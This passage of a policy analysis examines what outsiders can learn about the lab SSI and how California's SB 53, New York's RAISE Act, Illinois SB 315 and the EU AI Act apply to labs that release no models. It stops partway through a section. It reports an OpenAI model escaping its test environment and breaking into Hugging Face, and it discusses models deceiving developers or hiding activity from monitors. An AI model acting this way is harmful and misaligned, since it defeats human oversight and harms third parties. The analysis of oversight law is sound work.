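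Staff profiles on LinkedIn can show how fast a company is growing and which specialists it is hiring. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that SSI discouraged employees from naming the company on their profiles, so counting profiles would understate its headcount. Departures are easier to see but harder to interpret. When Daniel Gross left, SSI thanked him for "early contributions" and gave no reason for his departure. He went to Meta, which was making very large offers to AI researchers that summer, so he may have left more for the money than because of any doubts about SSI.

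The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so one that SSI filed in July 2026 might not appear until January 2028. An applicant that seeks no protection abroad can ask the office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent. Many AI companies prefer to keep training methods as trade secrets anyway, so an outsider can infer almost nothing from finding no patents. A published application, though, would describe the technology in detail and name its inventors.

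Court files are the best of these records when they exist, because witnesses testify under oath and the other side's lawyers choose the questions. In October 2025 Sutskever gave a deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and its release revealed a 52-page memo in which he had set out his complaints about Altman. Similar records about SSI would require someone to sue it, but a company with no customers and few former employees has few likely plaintiffs.

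### Interviews, and the model that did not arrive

Interviews are good evidence of what a founder wants people to believe at the time, so the date matters. Sutskever's conversation with Patel, in which he loosened SSI's plan to release nothing, almost certainly took place in November 2025, the date given by 机器之心 and the forum post of highlights. If so, he was making a general comment about strategy eight months before the Nvidia deal. FutureSearch's timeline puts the conversation in July 2026, the month of the deal, which would make the remark look like preparation for a launch.

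A rumour the following month shows how several weak traces can come to look like one strong one. It had four sources.

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Globes lists Atreides among SSI's investors, but it is not one of the four investors named in Nvidia's announcement. If Globes is right, Baker was well placed to hear about SSI's plans and also stood to gain from excitement about the company.

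On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He named neither the model nor the lab. Andreessen Horowitz is an SSI investor, so he could plausibly have meant an SSI model, but the firm has also backed other AI developers, including Thinking Machines and Mistral.

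Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a lab outside the top group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training ends. He said he knew little and was passing on unverified rumour. 机器之心 combined the three remarks the next morning. It acknowledged that Casado had given no test results and that nobody had confirmed the breakthrough, but it ran a headline saying that Sutskever's new model might be coming.

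Globes, also on August 26, reported that an unnamed researcher at the University of Toronto had tried a model from "an anonymous company" and marvelled at its memory. It also cited unnamed experts who believed that SSI had already launched the model in secret to people close to Sutskever. The absence of a public launch can't disprove that claim.

Of the four people, only Baker had named SSI. Casado, Curran and the Toronto researcher could have been talking about other companies, and not necessarily the same one, but the reports linked their remarks to SSI because people were expecting a launch from it. No launch followed. Baker may have reported a real plan that slipped, but a second-hand date from an investor proved to be a poor guide. FutureSearch initially treated his remark as significant and in August gave a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce something before the end of 2026.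 By October it had cut that to 8%.

A leaked document would deserve more trust. In March 2026 Fortune found draft announcement material for an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that Anthropic had left publicly accessible, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. Reporters could ask the company about specific passages in its own text. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have its first frontier-class model around 2031, and expects it to come to light in a similar way, through leaks and expert judgement. But Anthropic had written the draft because it was preparing an announcement, and a lab that plans no announcements has fewer such drafts that could leak.

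### Why these traces say little about behaviour

The August reports also disagreed about safety. According to Globes, SSI's model could update its own weights while reading a document, and unnamed experts thought this should make it safer. 机器之心 warned that a model that updates itself too aggressively could change its behaviour and safety limits unpredictably. Both arguments relied on the same unconfirmed ability, and neither was based on observations of how the model behaved.

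Compute records are also limited evidence of safety. The number of operations in a training run roughly indicates a model's abilities, but its behavior depends on what its developers trained it on, what they rewarded and what restrictions they put around it, and none of these appear on an invoice or in a satellite photograph. For example, the GPT-5.6 Sol that helped break into Hugging Face and the safeguarded version that customers used came from the same training run.

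An accident that harms someone outside the lab can reveal how a model behaves, as the one at Hugging Face did. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on people who have seen the model at work.

### Staff as a source

Employees can know about all five claims, including the ones that leave no trace outside the lab. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to officials or managers, but the public may never see those reports. An employee who resigns publicly gives up a salary to make the point, which is some evidence of sincerity. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI carried more weight because he had given up his job there. But it contained no test results, and people who resign are usually still bound by confidentiality agreements.

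Contracts can suppress even general criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms and released former staff from them, and Altman apologised. Before it, outsiders could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for contentment. Nobody has published SSI's exit agreements, so it is unclear how much its former employees are free to say.

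A more recent dispute at OpenAI is harder to judge. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

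Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to inform an evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need the messages to METR, the rules as they stood at the time and a record of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke them. OpenAI controls most of that. Neither the dismissals nor OpenAI's denial shows whether it was hiding a dangerous result. But whichever side was right, the dismissals make silence from the remaining staff less reassuring, because people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator have a reason to keep quiet.

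SSI's small staff alone makes leaks less likely. If each employee of an AI company had a 1% chance in any year of telling a journalist something important, a company with 5,000 employees would produce about 50 such leaks a year. A company with 50 employees would average one every two years, and would have a 60% chance of no leaks in a given year.

The real rate at SSI is probably lower. In a lab of that size, only a handful of people may know the result of a particular test, so a leaker would be easy to identify. Every employee is likely to know the founders personally, and many probably hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. The Wall Street Journal reported that SSI made job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before they entered its offices. Another year of public silence from its staff would be close to what an outsider should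 expect whether the lab's safety work is good or bad.

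## What United States law requires of a lab with no revenue and no release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some employees who report dangers at an AI lab, and SSI has an office in Palo Alto. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It also requires AI developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but its heaviest duties apply to companies with large revenues, and some of the lighter ones begin only when a company releases a model. SSI has no known revenue and has released nothing, so little of the law can apply to it.

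### Three questions that settle a lab's duties in California

An outsider can work out what SB 53 requires of a lab from whether it has begun a large enough training run, whether it has deployed the model, and how much revenue it had last year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the statute, including its definitions.

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes the run. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), so a lab can also pass the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. The law does not require a company to tell the state that it has become a frontier developer, so California may not know that the law covers a secretive lab.

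The revenue test combines the gross revenue of the lab and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. If the total exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, the lab is a large frontier developer.

| Position of the lab | Duties under SB 53 | Civil penalty under section 22757.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Has not begun training above 10^26 operations | None | None |
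| Has begun training; no deployment; revenue of $500 million or less | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; respect and post whistleblower rights | None |
| Has begun training and has deployed; revenue of $500 million or less | The same, plus a short transparency report with basic facts about the model | None |
| Has begun training; no deployment; revenue above $500 million | The same as the second row, plus a published safety framework, summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months, and an anonymous reporting channel for staff | Up to $1 million per violation |
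| Has begun training and has deployed; revenue above $500 million | All of the above, with risk assessments and their results in the transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation |

SSI belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on whether it has started such a run, which outsiders do not know.

The $8 billion that investors have put into SSI does not count as revenue, because it came from selling shares. It is less clear whether interest counts, because SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". If SSI kept all $8 billion in the bank at 4%, it would earn $320 million a year, which is under the $500 million limit. At that rate, a lab would need about $12.5 billion in cash to reach the limit on interest alone, and a court would have to agree that interest counts.

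The test also lags because it uses the previous year's revenue. Suppose SSI released a model in January 2027 and earned $100 million a month from it. It would take in $1.2 billion that year but would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then, it would have to publish only the short transparency report, which covers the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report does not have to mention safety tests.

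### The duties that remain

If SSI has begun a run above the threshold, it must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model, and this results in death or bodily injury;
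- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

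These definitions leave a gap on security. If a foreign government copied SSI's weights, SSI would not have to tell California unless the theft led to someone's death or injury. Amendments to the bill that addressed opponents' concerns limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The fourth category, which covers deception by a model, matters most for a lab that does not release its models because it applies even when no one is harmed. However, the lab can report the deception only if it notices it.

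California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, so an outsider might learn that incidents occurred in the industry but not whether SSI had one.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban arguably covers SSI's promise that safety "always remains ahead", since the promise is still on the company's website. But the promise describes an intention, and the law excuses statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. To show a violation, a prosecutor would need evidence that SSI kept making the promise after, for example, a model got past its safeguards in an internal test.

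A specific claim would be easier to prove false than a vague one. If SSI announced that none of its models could break out of its test environment, and its logs showed that one had, the announcement would be a clear violation unless SSI had honestly and reasonably missed the escape. A cautious lawyer therefore has reason to advise against publishing claims that outsiders could check. SB 53 counters that incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but SSI can keep its claims vague.

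### Protection for staff

The whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A lab may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop the employee from reporting, so a confidentiality agreement at SSI could not lawfully block such a report.

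The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In a lab of about 50 people, that might include most of the researchers or only one or two, depending on how the company divides the work. According to the committee's analysis, amendments removed contractors, so outside testers have no protection under these rules. Staff who are not covered can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

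SB 53 also limits protection to disclosures made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 were in a dispute over contact with METR, and SB 53 would not by itself protect a message to METR.

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending one each year and getting an acknowledgement. A reporter could ask SSI or a former employee whether the company does this. A notice that cited SB 53 would suggest that SSI's lawyers think it has begun a frontier-scale training run. A missing notice would be weaker evidence that they don't, since the company might have overlooked the rule.

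### Who could enforce the duties

The penalty section, 22757.15, applies to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. SSI would have to report an incident, but the section sets no fine for SSI if it fails to.

Employees have the strongest remaining remedy. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek a quick court order to stop it, and recover legal fees after winning. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The remedy makes retaliation risky for a small lab, but nobody can use it to obtain a missing incident report.

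Prosecutors might also use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and district attorneys sue over any unlawful business practice and seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties and leaves existing remedies in place, so a prosecutor could argue that hiding an incident was an unlawful practice. SSI could reply that the legislature deliberately chose to fine only large developers, and a court might agree. Even if the prosecutor won, the fine would be trivial for SSI, and a court order to hand over the report would matter more.

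If SSI misled its investors about safety, they would have separate claims under securities law, regardless of the company's revenue or how much computing it used.

### An investor, a private trial and an escaped model

Nvidia earns far more than $500 million a year, so SSI would become a large frontier developer if Nvidia were its affiliate. Affiliate status depends on control, which SB 53 does not define. California's corporate law generally treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. The reported $5 billion investment would have bought Nvidia roughly 15% of SSI at its last published valuation of $32 billion. SSI was probably worth more by July 2026, which would make the stake smaller. Nvidia had also invested earlier, but a holding of about 15% would not normally amount to control.

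A contract can give an investor control over a company that its shares alone would not. If Nvidia could appoint most of SSI's directors or decide its budget, a regulator would have a serious argument that the companies were affiliates. A right to block a sale of SSI would be much weaker evidence of control, because many minority investors have that right. SSI has not published its agreements with Nvidia, so an outsider should ask who appoints the board.

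Under SB 53, a lab does not deploy a model by giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it. An investor who spends an afternoon testing a model before buying shares is probably evaluating it. If the investor's staff then use it for their ordinary work for two months, the lab has probably deployed it. If the rumour that SSI secretly launched a model to people close to Sutskever were true, and the model exceeded the threshold, SB 53 might already require SSI to produce a transparency report, though only the short one.

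The July 2026 escape at OpenAI is a useful test of the incident definition. In ordinary language, the break-in at Hugging Face was both a loss of control and a cyberattack. Under SB 53, it probably was not a critical safety incident:

- The models took test answers, not the weights of a frontier model, and neither company reported an injury.
- Nobody has reported harm anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion, so a catastrophic risk did not come true.
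- OpenAI lost control of the models, but the loss did not kill or injure anyone.
- The models got around OpenAI's controls, but breaking through a technical barrier is not clearly a "deceptive technique" against the developer.

The last point comes closest to applying. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would escape its environment, so it could not easily rely on the exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour. The escape also arguably showed a higher catastrophic risk. If the logs showed that the models had disguised their activity from OpenAI's monitors, the company would probably have had to report the incident. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether it did.

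A lab like SSI could therefore have the same accident, learn that its model had attacked another company, and not have to report it to California under SB 53. The victim could still sue or go to the police.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one, much closer to California's SB 53, in March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments added the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope, definitions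 and core duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
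| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| AI-specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

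New York's shorter deadline would make little practical difference to SSI. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and SSI has no known office there. A data centre or a few researchers in New York might bring SSI within the law, but otherwise it would have no duty to report to the state. California's law has no such clause, and SSI has an office in California anyway.

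A lab that never releases a model can stay out of New York by choosing where it puts its staff and servers. Lawyers often describe the three laws as a national standard. The usual reason, given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that developers of advanced models will deploy and operate them in these states and across the country. That reasoning works for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have customers across the country, but not for a lab that releases nothing.

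New York also fines only large developers, and its act gives private citizens no new right to sue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. It included penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences, and whistleblower protection for employees and contractors, according to California's committee, which compared the two bills that September. The amended act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

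Two features of the New York act could become useful to outsiders. First, large developers that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state must, if privately held, file a statement naming anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Such a filing from a lab like SSI would be good evidence on the insulation claim, but SSI has too little revenue to have to file one. Second, the new office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The act does not limit that power to large developers, so New York could ask more of smaller ones without a new statute, though it would still need the developer to have a connection to the state and a way to punish those that refused.

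#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act and may differ from it.

A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The lab can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted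 copy.

The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, which include following its own framework. Such an audit supports the process claim much better than the capability claim, since a lab can follow a weak framework perfectly. But the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. Outsiders could therefore learn something from an audit of a lab that had released nothing, provided the lab had more than $500 million in revenue.

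SSI would be outside the audit rule for the same reason it is outside California's framework rule. It would still have to report incidents if the Illinois act covers it. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois penalties, and there is no private right to sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the act as substantially modelled on the other two. If Illinois also copied New York's penalty wording, it cannot fine a smaller developer either. The penalty section of the signed version would show whether it did.

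In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares all three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He also argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for companies that have published detailed commitments, but SSI has published only one sentence of them, and none of the three laws requires a lab without revenue to write more.

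### Why lawmakers chose revenue

According to the committee's analysis, the two tiers place basic duties on every developer above the computing threshold and stricter ones on "better-resourced" developers. Cost was also a political issue. While narrowing the bill to answer opponents, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

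Anthropic, which backed SB 53, defended the bill's revenue limit, writing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued that the limit puts responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. However, the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

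Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the law should focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a highly capable model. Their members include large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had to meet the same requirements. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an independent report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, had also concluded that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable".

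The California report says that a threshold based on company size can miss small developers of influential models and cover big companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem because a company must also meet the computing threshold, but it does not address the first.

The argument about burdens is weak for SSI because writing a safety framework would be a tiny expense for a lab with $8 billion from investors. A run of 10^26 operations is so expensive that the computing test already excludes most companies that could not afford to write a framework. The revenue test then exempts companies that can pay for such a run but have little revenue.

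SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. It could have applied to a lab like SSI before the lab sold anything. The cost test was flawed because cheaper chips would let the same training run fall below the threshold. Newsom objected that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

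A revenue limit has the practical advantage that a company can check its accounts on January 1 and know its tier for the year. A limit on spending or on money raised would need rules about what to count and when, though lawmakers could write them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that drawing the line too broadly would impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. That is a fair worry about the computing threshold, but a rule for labs that had raised over $1 billion and trained a frontier model would add very few companies.

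### The yearly review of the definitions

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must aim for a definition of "large frontier developer" that applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". That wording does not mention revenue, and SSI is well resourced by any ordinary standard. The department could recommend a definition that counts money raised or spent on computing.

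The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether people other than the developer can verify the result. Every current threshold has a problem with verification, because outsiders cannot check how many computing operations a secretive lab has used, and private companies rarely publish their revenue. Money raised is somewhat easier to verify, because after many private share sales companies file a public notice, Form D, with the federal securities regulator that gives the amount sold. Some companies use a legal route that does not require the notice, so a rule based on funding would need its own reporting duty.

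In early December 2026 the deadline for the first report was still almost four weeks away. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on November 10, still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". Carnegie and the libertarian Reason Foundation are very different organisations, so their agreement that the definitions need upkeep carries some weight.

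The department can recommend changes to the definitions, but making them would take a new act of the legislature, because amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust them by regulation. Even if the department used its first report to propose covering well-funded labs without revenue, SSI would probably remain outside the upper tier for most of 2027.

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute sets safety duties specifically for frontier developers. A 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked it. Federal safety testing before release is voluntary. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) wrote on December 2 that the federal government was still relying on workarounds and laws written for other purposes. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

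Members of Congress made several attempts at AI legislation in 2026. In June, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a newly circulated draft, apparently the bipartisan Great American AI Act, as focused on developers of powerful models while leaving most companies that only use AI outside its direct scope. That focus suits a lab that develops models and never sells them, but a bill aimed at developers can still miss SSI if its duties start at release or depend on revenue, as most of SB 53's do.

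The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Restrepo (2026), writing for a company that sells software to lobbyists, said in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill would cover a lab without revenue or customers only if at least some of its duties began with training or internal use and had no revenue floor. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, set out her own framework, which critics were discussing in October.

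The dispute over state law has made all of these harder to pass. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules with a single standard. Trump pushed in the same direction with an executive order in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that the order cannot stop states from passing laws but tries to discourage them with the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press in June that states were still passing AI laws, though narrower ones, while Congress stalled.

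If Congress replaced state rules such as SB 53 with a law that applied only to released models, SSI would lose even its few remaining duties in California. Its safety staff could also lose their special protection, depending on how broadly Congress worded the override. A federal law that left state rules in place could only add to SSI's duties.

Neither outcome looked likely before the end of 2026. H.R. 9925 will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Until a federal law passes, the duties of a lab like SSI will depend mainly on California law and on whether the lab has begun a training run, which the state has no routine way to detect.

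## Whether the EU AI Act reaches a model that is never placed on the market

Unlike California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 computing operations to train. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the deadline can fall before training ends. But the Act mainly regulates what companies supply to the European market. SSI has supplied nothing there and has no known office in the EU, so it is unclear whether the Act requires it to notify the Commission or do anything else.

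The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and have two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

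At the Blackwell speeds and prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million and takes 12 days on 10,000 chips. SSI has $8 billion and more than two years of research behind it, so it has probably passed the EU threshold, though it may not have reached the American one yet.

### The definitions

The Act distinguishes a model (the trained weights) from an AI system, which adds the software, tools and permissions that let people use the model. The table paraphrases the provisions that matter for a lab with no releases.

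| Provision | Content | Consequence for a lab that releases nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), scope | Covers anyone, in any country, who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, or who places an AI system on that market or puts one into service in the EU | Being American is no defence |
| Article 3(3), provider | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free | Development alone does not make a lab a provider |
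| Article 3(9) and (10), placing on the market | The first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free | A free trial can count |
| Article 3(11), putting into service | Supplying an AI system for first use to whoever will operate it, or for the developer's own use in the EU | Own use can count, but only of a system, and only in the EU |
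| Article 3(63), general-purpose model | Leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market | Ordinary laboratory work is outside the definition |
| Article 2(6), scientific research | Leaves out models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Could exempt a pure research model |
| Article 2(8), earlier development | Leaves out research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions | Training alone does not bring a lab under the Act |

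The word "before" in these exclusions can be read in two ways when a lab never intends to release a model. On one reading, such a model is always in the period before release, so the exclusion never ends. On the other, the exclusion covers only preparation, and a lab has stopped preparing once its staff rely on a finished model every day.

SSI would have difficulty using the scientific exemption in Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year, and as product-oriented when it aims to develop a product or improve its production. Pistillo suggests that scientific research would include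 training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves, and that making training more efficient would be product-oriented.

The analogy is loose, as Pistillo admits, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and used for science. But a company that promised a product in its founding statement can hardly claim that its models are only for science.

### A lab's own use of its model

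Recital 97 deals with internal use most directly. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text, which makes four relevant points:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
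- The duties do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the harm they could do.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

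If a lab has its newest model write the training code for the next one, the internal-process exemption appears to apply. However, the sentence on systemic risk appears to remove that exemption for a powerful model. The research exclusion might then exempt the model again.

Pistillo argues that the Act probably covers such a model. A frontier model is of little use to a lab's staff until engineers connect it to code, computers and other tools, which makes it part of an AI system. When the lab gives that system to its staff, it puts the system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market, and the lab becomes its provider even though no outsider has used it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, since the Act could cover narrow, weaker systems used inside a company while missing the most capable ones.

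The argument has two weaknesses. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems, but not models, into service, so Pistillo needs a recital to fill the gap. He also cites an example in the Commission's guidelines in which a company places a model on the market by using it for internal processes, but the example covers only processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An ordinary coding assistant in a research lab meets neither condition.

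Even if Pistillo is right, a lab's own use of a model counts only if it happens in the EU. SSI's staff in California and Israel could use a model for years without meeting that condition, although a single researcher using it from Paris might meet it. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when a lab's European staff apply research findings that its model produced abroad. That provision does not mention general-purpose models, so it would not by itself subject the lab to the duties on them.

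Pistillo calls the whole question open. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the analysis, also calls it open, even though Apollo has campaigned for more attention to internal use. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. That is sensible advice for a lab with European staff, but SSI has less reason to worry.

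### The two-week notice

The duty to notify has a better chance of reaching an unreleased model, because it is the only duty in the Act that can clearly apply before a model meets the compute threshold. The current official text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers normally know this in advance because they have to reserve the chips, so the Commission asks them in its guidelines to estimate the total training compute before they start the main training run and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

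The total includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data and to fine-tune the model. It excludes safety tests and exploratory experiments run only to learn something. A lab like SSI could therefore use far more than 10^25 operations on research without having to notify the Commission. The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30%, so a lab that honestly estimated 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than the threshold.

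#### Why it might bind before release

The strongest evidence that duties can arise before a model is placed on the market is the wording about a threshold that a model "will" meet. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If nobody could be a provider until that day, nobody could owe a notice during training, and the wording would have no effect. Courts generally avoid such readings.

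The European Commission's guidelines also support the early duty. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run and expects providers of systemic-risk models to manage the risks from then on. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (general-purpose AI models) also describes the lifecycle duties as starting with that run.

#### Why it might not

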